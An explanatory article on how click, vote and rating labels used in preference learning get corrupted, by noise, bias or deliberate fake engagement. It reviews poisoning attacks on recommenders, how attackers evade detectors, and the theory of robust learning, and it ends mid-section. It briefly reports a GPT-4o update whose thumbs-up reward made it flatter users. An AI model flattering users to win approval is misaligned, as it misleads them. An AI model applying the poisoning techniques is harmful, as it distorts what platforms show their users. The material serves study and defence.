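# Adversarial and random corruption of behavioral labels in preference learning

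## What are logged behavioral labels, and how do they go wrong?

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that estimates what people want from their past choices. An algorithm uses these choices to fit a function that scores every option, with higher scores for the options a person would probably prefer. Recommender systems, which pick the next video or product to show someone, work this way. So do search engines that use clicks to order their results, and chatbots trained partly on users' votes on their answers.

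People sometimes state a preference outright, for instance by giving a film four stars out of five. Much more often, they click, watch or buy something, and the system infers a preference from that. Researchers call this inferred evidence implicit feedback. It is attractive because there is so much of it. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that most users don't regularly rate things, while clicks and views accumulate through ordinary use. The drawback is that the system has to interpret each click without asking the user what it meant.

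Researchers disagree about whether thumbs-up buttons give explicit or implicit feedback. Hu, Koren and Volinsky count them as explicit in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) call such signals implicit in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta on training a chatbot with emoji reactions. The distinction hardly matters for how records go wrong, and the term "logged behavioral label" covers both kinds. It means any recorded action (a click, view, purchase or vote) that a learner treats as evidence of preference. The learner is the algorithm together with the model it trains.

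### From an action to a label

The simplest way to turn behavior into training data is a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A cell holds 1 if the user interacted with the item and 0 if not. Training treats the ones as items the user likes and the zeros, or a sample of them, as items the user doesn't like. Earlier work made the "default assumption" that a 1 means interest, according to *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* (2026). The zeros are even less reliable, because a user may have no interest in an item or may never have come across it. *Towards Reliable Negative Sampling for Recommendation with Implicit Feedback via In-Community Popularity* (2026) stresses that the table alone cannot separate these cases.

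Hu and colleagues, who were building a recommender for television shows, stored a binary label and a confidence weight for each viewer and show. The label was 1 if the person had watched any of the show and 0 otherwise. The weight was 1 + 40 × the amount watched, where 0.7 means 70% of the show and 2 means two full viewings. A show watched once in full therefore weighs 41 times as much as one never opened. This is sensible for honest viewers, because repeated viewing is less likely to be an accident. But the rule also gives more weight to shows that someone replays to manipulate the recommender.

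The loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels, and training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. For labels of 0 and 1, the usual choice is cross-entropy. If the model predicts a 1 with probability p, the loss is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when the label is 0. A prediction of 0.9 therefore gives a loss of about 0.11 if the label is 1 and about 2.30 if it is 0. At this level of confidence, one false label that contradicts a correct prediction adds about as much loss as twenty labels that agree with it.

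*BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012) identifies a problem with scoring each cell separately. The items marked 0 include the very ones that the system should later rank for the user, so a model flexible enough to fit the table perfectly would score them all at 0 and could not rank them. *BPR* instead trains on comparisons. If a user has viewed item A but not item B, the method assumes that the user prefers A to B and trains the model to order such pairs correctly.

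A comparison needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option to another depends only on the difference of their scores. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scored option's chance to about 73%, a lead of 2 to about 88%, and a lead of 3 to about 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities. The formula allows for people occasionally choosing the lower-scored option, so it already tolerates that kind of inconsistency in the data.

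Language model developers use the same formula. Usually, an annotator sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better one. The developers then train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. Its loss is −log of the Bradley-Terry probability of the annotator's choice. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

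Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, does without the separate reward model. The score of an answer becomes a constant, β, times the logarithm of a ratio: how likely the model in training is to write the answer, divided by how likely the starting model was to write it. Strictly, the reward also contains a term that depends on the prompt and is hard to compute, but both answers share it, and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference. What remains is a simple loss on pairs:

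loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Training on this loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and it does so most strongly for the pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. If the label is false, a model that ranks the pair correctly counts as mistaken, and the false pair gets a heavy weight.

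Votes on single answers don't require a comparison. Han and colleagues took conversations with Meta's assistant and labeled each answer 1 if the user had left a heart (a "Love Reaction") and 0 if not. They then trained a reward model to predict the chance of a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages had one, so they oversampled the positive cases until these made up 10% of a training set of one million examples. An answer without a heart may have been bad or fine, or the user may have just closed the window. Oversampling also amplifies hearts left for the wrong reason as much as sincere ones.

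### Three ways to be wrong

All of these methods assume that the recorded action reflects what the user likes. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) defines the resulting error, a false positive, as a cell where the log has a 1 but the user did not like the item. The definition doesn't cover how the 1 got there, which can happen in three quite different ways.

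**Random noise** is error that occurs by chance, regardless of what the learner will do with it. For example, a finger slips on a phone and opens the wrong video. Hu and colleagues mention the shopper who bought a gift for somebody else and the viewer who fell asleep with the television on. Such mistakes can be very common and still do little lasting harm. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) proved a version of this for search engines. They assumed that people who look at a relevant result click on it with some fixed probability, and that people who look at an irrelevant result click on it with a lower one. Under that assumption, once the learner has corrected for where each result stood on the page, enough data will still lead it to the best ranking. The proof depends on false clicks landing on every irrelevant result at the same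 rate, so that they don't change the order. In the noisiest of their simulations, 59.8% of clicks fell on irrelevant documents, and their method still improved as the log grew.

**Systematic bias** is error that consistently runs in one direction because of how a system presents items or how people tend to react to them. A classic example is position bias, where users click on the top result partly because it is at the top. In the model that Joachims and colleagues use, the chance of a click is the chance that the user looks at that rank multiplied by the chance of a click once the user has looked. In their standard simulation, users look at the tenth result only a tenth as often as the first. A learner that ignores this will mistake the effects of the old ranking for users' preferences. More data does not correct the mistake, and when they gave such a learner five times as many clicks, its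 rankings did not improve.

Other biases come from the users themselves. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes conformity bias, in which users echo public opinion, so their labels reflect the crowd more than their own taste. Votes on chatbot answers have a broadly similar bias. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable answers and that the feedback, along with other changes, had probably amplified the problem. The voters could all have been sincere. People also rarely leave a heart under a refusal, even a proper one, so Han and colleagues' reward model sometimes penalized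 correct refusals.

**Fabricated engagement** is behavior that someone, called the injector, produces to change what the system learns. The injector might be a seller who pays strangers to click on his listing, or a user who upvotes a chatbot's false answers hoping it will repeat them. An individual fabricated click can match an honest one in every logged field and differ only in its purpose.

The literature often treats bias as a kind of noise. In their denoising paper, Wang and colleagues list position bias among the causes of noisy interactions, and *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* lists clickbait as another. This is convenient if the aim is to discard bad clicks, but it groups together errors that behave differently, since a larger log averages out random errors but does not reduce bias.

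Position bias differs from fabrication because nobody produces it to steer the learner, so users have no reason to change their behavior when an engineer measures it. Joachims and colleagues measured it on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days they swapped the top result with one at a random rank between 1 and 21 and recorded how the click rate of the demoted result changed. They estimated that the chance of a user looking at a result fell to about 0.12 of its top-rank value at the lowest ranks. A learner can use such estimates to weight each click in inverse proportion to the chance that a user looks at that rank. Someone injecting false clicks would have a stake in such an experiment and a reason to change their behavior in response.

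Clickbait is hard to classify as biased or fabricated data. *Clicks can be Cheating* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) describes items whose title or cover draws the click but whose content disappoints. A model that learns from clicks comes to favor attractive covers, recommends more of them and collects more such clicks. The title may well be misleading on purpose, but real people click on it because they want what it promises, without thinking about the model. Judged by the purpose of the people clicking, the clicks are biased rather than fabricated. The distinction is less clear when a publisher tries out titles until the recommender picks one up, and there may be no clean way to draw it.

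### What marks fabricated engagement

If a single fabricated click can look just like a real one, telling them apart requires looking at many clicks. Three properties matter, and the example of a restaurant owner who wants to rank higher on a review app can illustrate each.

Fabricated engagement is *targeted* at chosen items. For example, a restaurant owner orders fifty glowing votes only for his own restaurant. Accidental taps are scattered across whatever people happen to be scrolling past. In a log of a million votes, fifty false ones are 0.005% of the total, but if the restaurant already had fifty honest votes, they are half of the learner's data on that restaurant.

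It is also *correlated*, meaning that many labels share one source. Suppose that all fifty votes come from accounts run by the owner's nephew. The log shows fifty customers, but the votes reflect the opinion of one person who isn't a customer. Many learners cannot represent this. Rendle and colleagues, for example, assume that all users act independently, so their model would count the nephew fifty times. Honest people's votes can also be correlated, so correlation alone doesn't prove manipulation. *ANCHOR* (2026) lists herd behavior among the things that distort implicit feedback, and a restaurant that appears on television will get a burst of votes from people who all saw the same program.

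Third, adversarial corruption is *adaptive*, meaning that it responds to the learner. The owner notices that votes from brand-new accounts have no effect on his ranking, so the nephew opens the accounts a month early and uses them to review a few cafés first. Accidental taps, by contrast, are as common after the app changes its filter as before.

Some people who inject false labels target them well but never adapt, while others may spread their activity so thinly across accounts that the correlation is hard to see. The loss function doesn't directly register where an error came from, so a false 1 in a given cell affects the model the same way whether it came from an accidental click, the item's prominent position on the page, or deliberate injection. A platform with few errors of any kind can perhaps ignore their source, but the source matters if the platform cleans its log on the assumption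 that errors happen by chance, because attackers can deliberately violate that assumption.

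## How does fabricated engagement differ from honest error in practice?

Platforms have a reason to disclose little about fabricated engagement, since the details would help the people who produce it. Facebook made a partial exception in 2013 and 2014, when its engineers and several university researchers published two papers on how they caught groups of accounts inflating likes and follower counts. The figures in those papers are out of date, but the behavior is still worth knowing about because it shows targeting, correlation and adaptation on a real platform, and because the researchers compared some of it with the behavior of ordinary users.

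### Accounts that act in lockstep

The evidence is strongest that fabricated engagement is more correlated than honest error. On Facebook, a user can like a Page (the profile of a business or other organization) only once, so anyone who wants to inflate the count needs many accounts. Because accounts are hard to get, Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) reasoned in *CopyCatch* that someone selling likes would reuse the same accounts for different customers, which they called lockstep behavior. A group of accounts is in lockstep if at least n of them liked the same m Pages, and if the likes on each Page all came within a fixed span of time, such as a week. The span can start on a different date for each Page, so with m set to 5, a seller who serves four customers in January and a fifth in July still fits the pattern.

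*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) extended the idea to Instagram follows, photo uploads, app installs and logins. Its detector, SynchroTrap, treats two actions as a match if they happen close together, for example within an hour, and have the same target or come from the same internet address. It then computes what fraction of two accounts' actions match and groups the accounts for which this fraction is high.

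The researchers took 1,000 accounts from an Instagram campaign of 7,000 and plotted a week of their follows next to those of 1,000 normal accounts. The campaign accounts followed the same people in batches, and they paused and resumed at the same times. The normal accounts showed hardly any correlation. Accidental follows would presumably look like the normal accounts, because nothing would cause a thousand people to tap the wrong button in the same hour.

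Cao and colleagues suspect that the timing comes from the business model. A customer typically orders a certain number of likes by a certain day, and the seller has to deliver them from a limited set of machines. If so, the correlation is a side effect of doing the work cheaply, and a seller whose customers allowed more time could avoid some of it.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap flagged 1,156 campaigns and more than two million accounts. For Page likes alone, it found 201 campaigns, 730,000 accounts and 357 million likes, or about 490 likes per account. Facebook's security staff inspected a random sample of these accounts by hand and confirmed that 99.0% of the sample were malicious.

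A prevalence figure like this one depends heavily on the detector that produced it. The percentage covers only accounts that the detector flagged, so it doesn't measure how many were missed. The team also discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts to avoid punishing innocent users, so the restaurant owner's nephew with his fifty accounts would not appear in these numbers. Facebook's other defenses had caught only 175,000 of the 730,000 accounts in the same month.

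### Fake likes from real people's accounts

Fabricated engagement can come from real people's accounts as well as fake ones. In February 2013, Beutel and colleagues picked 22 of their flagged clusters at random and investigated each by hand. All 22 were fraudulent, but fake accounts were behind only five. Malicious browser extensions had produced the likes in 13 clusters, and the other four involved stolen passwords, other malware or tricking the user. The likes in these 17 clusters came from real people's accounts, and most of the owners did not know what their accounts were doing.

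A sample of 22 is small. Even with no false alarms in it, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 13% or so. But Cao and colleagues found a similar mix for app installs, where malware accounted for 42.9% of the cases they classified, fake accounts for 28.6% and social engineering for 21.4%. (These percentages are exactly what 14 cases would give, so the decimals shouldn't impress anyone.)

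This matters for a learner because one person's history can then contain both honest and fabricated labels. Deleting the whole account would throw away good data, so Facebook invalidated only the actions that matched those of the rest of the cluster. Checking whether the account belongs to a real person would not help, since some of the accounts that SynchroTrap flagged ranked near the top when accounts were ordered by how well connected they were to legitimate users.

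### A small part of the log

The same data give a rough sense of how targeted the likes were. Facebook had more than 600 million daily users at the time, so two million malicious accounts were about a third of 1%. The likes were much more concentrated, because the average Page-like campaign delivered about 1.8 million of them to Pages that somebody had chosen.

Unfortunately, neither paper reports how many honest likes those Pages had, so the fraction of fabricated likes on a targeted Page remains unknown.

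### How injectors respond to detection

Cao and colleagues followed their detector for eleven weeks after Facebook deployed it. The number of accounts it caught each week for Page likes and Instagram follows fell after the first month and then settled at around 100,000. They suspect that the detector caused the drop, either because attackers ran out of fresh accounts or because attackers paused to protect the ones they had. But some sellers could also have changed their timing and escaped detection, and the number of caught accounts isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

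Beutel and colleagues calculated how much an injector would have to limit fake likes to escape detection. Suppose that the platform looks for 20 accounts liking the same five Pages, within a one-week window for each Page. (Facebook's real settings are secret.) An injector with 1,000 accounts can use all of them to like four Pages. After that, he can use at most 19 accounts a week on each further Page, which is fewer than three likes a day.

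This calculation assumes a greedy injector, who gives the first customers as many likes as possible. Dividing the accounts more cleverly might yield more, but finding the best division is a version of a problem that the mathematician Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951, which was still open in general when the calculation was made. The limit slows large orders but doesn't stop someone who needs only a few likes a day, and a few may be enough for an obscure item.

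DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues (2018), from Facebook and the University of California, San Diego, studied five businesses that advertised that they could inflate a customer's standing on Instagram. The services were designed to evade straightforward detection, attracted many customers and brought in over $1 million a month. This is evidence that people who sell fabricated engagement adapt to detection and have a commercial reason to keep doing so. However, the study covers only five businesses on one platform, and revenue is not a direct measure of how many false labels they produced.

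More recent figures measure other things. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) counted 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 marketplaces, with a total value of over $64 million. That is an average of nearly $1,700 per account, far too much to pay for an account used only for clicking, so many of them probably came with an audience. The count also covers accounts offered for sale, regardless of how buyers later used them.

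Surfshark (2026), a VPN company, compiled counts of the items that platforms remove. YouTube removes 3.6 billion spam-related comments a year, and Facebook an average of 4.7 billion pieces of spam. An engineer can't use these counts to estimate what fraction of training labels are fabricated, because a larger total could mean either more spam or better filters, and because comments are not the views and likes that a recommender learns from.

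### From simple fake profiles to optimized ones

Researchers can't observe what a live platform would have recommended without the fabricated data, so they have to measure its effect on a learner through experiments. They usually take a public dataset, add fake accounts, train a recommender on the mixture and calculate the hit ratio, which is the fraction of real users whose top recommendations include the target item. Most papers express the budget, or number of fake accounts, as a percentage of the real ones.

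Each fake account gives the target a high rating and also rates a few other items, known as filler. The account needs filler because most recommenders use collaborative filtering, which suggests to each person what similar people liked, and an account that has rated only the target isn't similar to anyone.

The oldest methods fill fake profiles by simple rules. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, trace two of them to a 2004 paper by Shyong Lam and John Riedl. In a random attack, the attacker picks filler items arbitrarily and draws their ratings from the site's overall distribution. In an average attack, each rating is drawn from that item's own distribution, so the account roughly agrees with the majority about every item it rates except the target. A bandwagon attack, which came later, includes some well-liked items to link the account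 to the many users who like them. These attacks require some idea of what people like and how they rate it, but no knowledge of the recommendation algorithm.

The weakness of a fixed rule is that defenders can learn it, as Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, point out in their survey of the field. Later attacks use an optimization algorithm to choose the fake data for a particular recommender. This is a problem on two levels, because the injector doesn't control the model. He controls some of its training data, and must predict what the platform's training will make of it:

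choose F to maximize A(θ\*), where θ\* is the θ that minimizes L(θ; D and F together).

Here D is the honest data, F is the fake data, which must stay within the budget, L is the ordinary training loss, and θ is the model's parameters. A measures how well the trained model serves the injector, for instance by the target's hit ratio. The platform solves the inner problem whenever it trains, without knowing about the outer one. Accidental clicks differ from fake data because nobody chooses them to increase A.

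Finding the best F exactly is usually infeasible, because testing each candidate requires retraining the model, and because ratings come in whole stars, so the injector can't adjust them continuously. Fang and colleagues instead approximated the solution by building one fake account at a time and replacing the hit ratio with a smoother quantity.

### The same budget with and without optimization

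The recommender under attack represents users and items as a network, with a link wherever a user has rated an item. For each user, it simulates a random walk that starts from that user and keeps returning there, then recommends the items the walk reaches most often. A fake account adds new paths from popular parts of the network to the target item. The experiments used star ratings, but clicks or purchases could also create links.

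Fang and colleagues used one dataset of movie ratings from 943 users and another of Amazon video ratings from 5,073 users. The table gives the percentage of real users who had the target in their top ten, for a budget of 1%. An unpopular target had at most five honest ratings. "Known" means that the attacker knew the algorithm, its settings and everyone's ratings. In the "unknown" rows, the attacker designed the profiles for the network recommender, but the platform used matrix factorization, a common method that describes each user and item by a short list of numbers.

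| Algorithm | Data and target | No attack | Random | Average | Bandwagon | Optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Videos, unpopular target | 0.01% | 3.17% | 3.23% | 3.14% | 5.76% |
| Known | Videos, any target | 0.19% | 3.77% | 3.97% | 3.72% | 6.25% |
| Known | Movies, any target | 0.22% | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.69% |
| Unknown | Videos, any target | 0.01% | 41.42% | 41.49% | 41.42% | 41.58% |
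| Unknown | Movies, any target | 1.04% | 1.25% | 1.25% | 1.25% | 1.24% |

The paper's headline claim, that the attack can multiply a target's exposure by about 580, comes from the first row. It is correct but easy to misread, because it compares the attack with no attack. Randomly filled profiles multiply the same exposure by about 317, so optimization accounts for a factor of 1.8. The starting exposure is also only 0.01%, so even a small absolute increase is a large multiple.

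Targeting explains most of the gain. On the video data, a 1% attack uses about 51 fake accounts with 11 ratings each, which adds about 560 false ratings, or 1.1% of a log of almost 49,000. If the same number of accidental errors were spread evenly over the 10,843 videos, about one video in nineteen would receive one. In the attack, 51 of the false ratings go to one video with at most five honest ratings, so at least 91% of the data on that video is false.

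Optimizing the profiles seems to help mainly when the attacker knows the algorithm. When the attacker got only one of its settings wrong, the optimized profiles became less effective but still did much better than the older methods. The advantage practically disappeared when the attacker assumed the wrong algorithm. The platform was still vulnerable in that case, since even the crudest profiles reached 41% of users on the video data. Fang and colleagues think this is because matrix factorization does poorly on such sparse data, and an item that suddenly has many ratings stands out. On the movie data, which are much denser, no method achieved much at this budget.

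The assumption that an attacker knows the algorithm and all ratings is mainly useful as a worst case. Some sites publish ratings, which an outsider could collect, but watch time and clicks are normally private. In their survey, Wang and colleagues say that attackers typically have limited knowledge of both the data and the algorithm. The rows marked "unknown" are closer to that situation, though they cover only one wrong guess.

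Fang and colleagues also trained a classifier to spot fake users by their rating patterns. The test favored the defender, because the training examples came from the same attack. At the 1% budget, the classifier still missed 39% of the optimized fake users on the movie data and 22% on the video data, and it flagged about 5% and 7% of the real users, respectively. Removing all flagged users from the video data cut the optimized attack's hit ratio for an arbitrary target from 6.25% to 1.97%, compared with 0.08% without an attack.

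### How few accounts are enough?

On a platform with a million users, a budget of 1% means 10,000 fake accounts, and skeptics have reasonably doubted that anyone would create that many. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries budgets of 0.1% and 0.05%. To promote an unappealing target item indirectly, the fake accounts promote a second item, the trigger, that the intended audience is more likely to accept. They also interact with the target, so that the recommender learns to associate the two. A two-level optimization refines the rest of each profile.

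The experiments used implicit feedback from Amazon, the game store Steam and the film site MovieLens. On Amazon's book data, a 0.05% share of fake accounts meant five accounts. In the main test, which aimed at a group of users with similar tastes, the target item never reached anyone's top 20 recommendations without an attack, and an earlier injection method didn't change that. IndirectAD raised the hit ratio to 0.381% with five accounts and 1.143% with ten.

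The hit ratios for books in this test are all multiples of 0.0952%, or one in 1,050, so 0.381% probably means four appearances in 1,050 lists. A separate test on the book data targeted randomly chosen users and reported the spread between runs. Five accounts achieved 0.19% (±0.05), compared with 0.15% (±0.03) for the earlier method, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The MovieLens result is weaker still. The hit ratio was 6.20% with a single fake account and 5.82% without an attack, but another run without an attack gave 5.36%, so the two clean runs differ by more than the supposed effect. The evidence for 0.1% is much stronger. In the test with random users, ten accounts achieved 0.74%, compared with 0.31% for the earlier method, and the spreads do not come close to overlapping.

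Mao and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the platform's algorithm but has part of its data and trains a substitute model on it. This is plausible for a shop with public reviews, and Amazon and Steam data are available to researchers. It is less plausible for a private log of viewing times, and Mao and colleagues concede that data from an unrelated site might not work as well.

The 0.381% also comes from a case where the attacker happened to guess the platform's model correctly. His substitute and the platform's model were both the confidence-weighted method of Hu and colleagues, with the same settings. Against two neural networks, the same five accounts achieved 0.095% and 0.476%, so the attack can sometimes work even when the attacker guesses wrong.

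Detection is an open question. An existing detector of fake profiles scored no higher than 0.22 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is strange, because reversing its verdicts would have scored at least 0.78. Mao and colleagues also built a simple detector that looks at which items appear together in a profile, and it scored 0.72 with ten fake accounts. Weakening the link between trigger and target made the attack harder to detect but less effective. The detector's score fell to 0.61, and the target's hit ratio fell from 0.74% to 0.40%.

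Whether such budgets are realistic depends on the size of the platform. With a million users, 0.05% is 500 accounts, which is ordinary, since 80% of the campaigns SynchroTrap found used fewer than 1,000. With Facebook's 600 million daily users, it would be 300,000, while even the largest of those campaigns typically involved a few thousand. Nobody has shown that an attack on a platform of that size would need the same percentage of accounts as one on a dataset of 22,000 readers. Mao and colleagues don't claim this, and they note that a real attacker would also face registration costs, bot detection and timing checks, which their experiments leave out.

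## How are random and adversarial corruption defined mathematically?

Experiments with fake profiles test particular attacks, so they can't rule out a more effective one. Theorists instead fix how much of the data may be wrong and who chooses the errors, then ask how accurate any learner could be in the worst case.

The usual setup treats the log as a list of n records, each pairing a situation x, such as a user looking at an item, with a label y, such as like or dislike. The uncorrupted records are independent draws from one unknown distribution. A corruption model specifies how the log can change before the learner gets it.

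### Errors that occur by chance

In the simplest model, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed in 1988, each label flips independently with the same probability η, which is below one half. In a click log with η = 0.2, one label in five is on average recorded as its opposite, regardless of the item or user.

Suppose that a fraction p of users like an item. A recorded like is either a real like that survived, with probability (1 − η)p, or a dislike that flipped, with probability η(1 − p). Adding these gives

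observed like rate = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = (1 − 2η)p + η.

If p is 0.6 and η is 0.2, the observed rate is 0.56. Anyone who knows η can run the formula backwards:

p = (observed like rate − η) / (1 − 2η) = (0.56 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.6.

Flips of this kind move every like rate toward one half but don't change the order of the items, so a learner that only ranks items may not need the correction.

The correction also magnifies the sampling error, because it divides by 0.6. The learner here needs about 2.9 times as many votes as it would with clean data to reach the same precision, and at η = 0.4 it needs about 26 times as many. The remaining error still shrinks toward zero as the log grows. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) shows that this holds for any known corruption that a linear map can undo. Such corruption changes the constants in the paper's error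 bounds but not the rate of learning. At η = 0.5 no correction is possible, because every label is equally likely to be right or wrong.

Real errors are often more common in one direction than the other, so class-conditional noise has two flip rates. The chance that a like goes unrecorded is a, and the chance that a dislike is recorded as a like is b. If the true rate of likes is p, the observed rate is (1 − a − b)p + b. For example, most satisfied chatbot users never press the thumbs-up button. If 90% of them leave no vote and 1% of dissatisfied users press the button by mistake, an answer that pleases 60% of people gets a thumbs-up from only 6.4%. Anyone who knows both flip rates can solve the formula for p and recover the 60%.

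The flip rates may also depend on the situation x. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, writes them as a table T(x) that can vary with x, and notes that they may be higher for rare cases, which are harder to recognize and label. In a click log, a video whose thumbnail sits next to the close button would collect more mistaken clicks. A common restriction, named after the statistician Pascal Massart, caps every flip rate at some η below one half, so that an item most people like still gets mostly likes.

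The order of the items can change, however, when their flip rates differ. An item that 70% of people like shows a rate of 54% if its labels flip 40% of the time, so it falls behind an item with a true rate of 60% and no flips. Even though the flips are random, more data will only reinforce the wrong order unless someone measures the flip rates separately.

### Contamination from an unknown source

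Peter Huber's model, from 1964, gives up on knowing the pattern. Each record comes from the honest distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution Q with probability ε:

observed distribution = (1 − ε)P + εQ.

Here ε is the contamination share, and Q is arbitrary and unknown to the learner. For example, one in twenty votes on an item might come from people a seller has hired to vote as he tells them.

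Random flips are the special case of this model in which Q is the honest distribution with its labels reversed. The two models can therefore describe the same amount of error and differ only in the information the learner has about it.

That difference is enough to make some error permanent. Suppose that ε is 0.05, the log is endless, and 62% of the votes on an item are likes. There are at least two explanations:

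- 60% of honest users like the item, and all the fake votes are likes. The observed rate is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.62.
- About 65.3% of honest users like the item, and all the fake votes are dislikes. The observed rate is 0.95 × 0.653 = 0.62.

The data are identical in both cases, so no estimator can tell them apart, however clever it is and however many votes it has. Setting the two observed rates equal gives the size of the gap:

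If (1 − ε) × p_low + ε = (1 − ε) × p_high, then p_high − p_low = ε / (1 − ε), which is about 0.053 when ε = 0.05.

The same calculation applies to two different items, one that its seller promotes and one that a competitor attacks. Any single number the learner outputs will be wrong by at least half the gap, or 2.6 percentage points, for one of them.

*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) shows more generally that no method can distinguish two honest distributions under this kind of contamination if the total variation distance between them is at most ε/(1 − ε). Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For votes that are either like or dislike, it is the difference between the like rates.

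The paper also proves that, up to a constant factor, no method can have a worst-case error below the larger of its error on clean data and the error from this ambiguity. Only the clean-data error shrinks as the log grows. For an item that 60% of people like, the typical sampling error drops below 2.6 points at around 350 votes. Beyond that, collecting more votes with the same share of fakes doesn't help much.

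The problem arises because the platform doesn't know Q, the distribution of the fake votes. If it knew that exactly 5% of the votes were fake and that all of these were likes, it could calculate the share of likes among the real votes as (0.62 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 0.60. When 20% of the votes are corrupted, random flips at a known rate leave no permanent error, but an unknown Q can make a difference of 25 percentage points undetectable.

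The relevant ε is the local contamination share, the fraction of votes on this particular item that are fake. For the restaurant owner who ordered fifty votes, it is one half. The gap is then 1, so a restaurant that every honest customer likes can look the same as one that none of them like.

### Adversaries who see the data

In Huber's model, Q stays fixed as records are collected, and the fake records are independent of each other and of the honest ones. The model doesn't describe a seller who orders more likes when his ranking slips, because his fake records depend on earlier records.

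Leslie Valiant introduced a more flexible adversary in 1985, and Kearns and Li worked out how much of its interference a learner can tolerate in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. Under this *malicious noise*, records arrive one at a time, and the adversary independently has probability ε of being able to replace each one with any record he likes. He knows the learner's internal state and all earlier events, but not the records still to come. The equivalent in a click log would be malware that takes over a random 5% of clicks, where the author can't choose which clicks he gets but decides what each will be as it arrives.

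Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, removed that limit. Their "nasty" adversary sees the entire clean log before choosing which records to overwrite. Only the number of overwritten records is random, with the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of the biased coin. For example, a dishonest employee might go through the log and turn the likes that matter most to a competitor into dislikes. Statisticians call essentially the same adversary *strong contamination*, and usually let the adversary replace a fixed share ε of the sample.

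Blanc and Gregory Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, study how much an adversary gains from seeing the sample. An oblivious adversary chooses the corrupted distribution before the sample is drawn, while an adaptive one sees the sample first. Even the oblivious adversary can be assumed to know the algorithm, because the guarantees must hold for every corruption within the budget, including the worst one for that algorithm. Someone who studies a platform's filter for months but never sees the sample in its private log therefore counts as oblivious.

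Blanc and Valiant prove that seeing the log gives the adversary little advantage if the learner collects a larger log than it needs and trains on a random part of it. The log only has to be polynomially larger, but their bound grows with the fourth power of the original sample size. An algorithm that normally needs a thousand records might therefore need a trillion, before counting the bound's other factors. The true requirement may well be much lower, although they also describe a task where it is roughly quadratic.

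The theorem suggests that keeping data private adds little robustness, which gives a platform a reason not to rely on the secrecy of its log. However, the theorem covers a log collected once, not a system that keeps learning from responses to what it shows.

### How much error is unavoidable?

In the theory of malicious and nasty noise, error is the probability that the trained rule mislabels a new uncorrupted record. The theory assumes that each situation has one correct label, so its results don't directly apply to an item that 60% of people like. But the limits come from the same argument that two explanations can produce the same data, which Kearns and Li call the method of induced distributions.

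Suppose that a fraction w of the honest votes concern one factual question, and that honest voters all agree on the answer. The learner has no prior information about whether the right label is like or dislike. An adversary adds opposite votes on that question until both labels are equally common. The honest votes on it make up (1 − ε)w of the log and the adversary's votes make up ε, so they balance when w = ε/(1 − ε). The learner then has no basis for choosing between the labels. If it picks the wrong one, it mislabels every future record about this question, which is an error of 5.3% when ε = 0.05.

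A nasty adversary gets the same balance by overwriting half of the honest votes on the question. Each overwrite shifts the margin by two votes because it removes an honest vote and adds a false one. The adversary therefore corrupts only w/2 of the log, so a budget of ε is enough for a question that makes up 2ε of the log. The unavoidable error is then 10%.

With enough data, learners can come arbitrarily close to both limits by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest records, although finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computation. Random flips impose no such limit. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) recall in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that many efficient algorithms can learn to any accuracy at any flip rate a fixed margin below one half.

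Kearns and Li state their limit as a maximum malicious share for a given error. A learner that has to keep its error under 10% can tolerate a malicious share of at most 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that as the malicious share approaches this limit, the number of examples must grow at least with the inverse square of the remaining distance.

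These floors hold for rules that always give the same answer in the same situation. A rule that randomly answers "like" half of the time on the contested question is wrong only half of the time, whichever label is correct. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives the best achievable errors for such randomized rules, which amount to reporting a probability instead of a single answer. The table lists the floors, with their values at ε = 0.05 in brackets.

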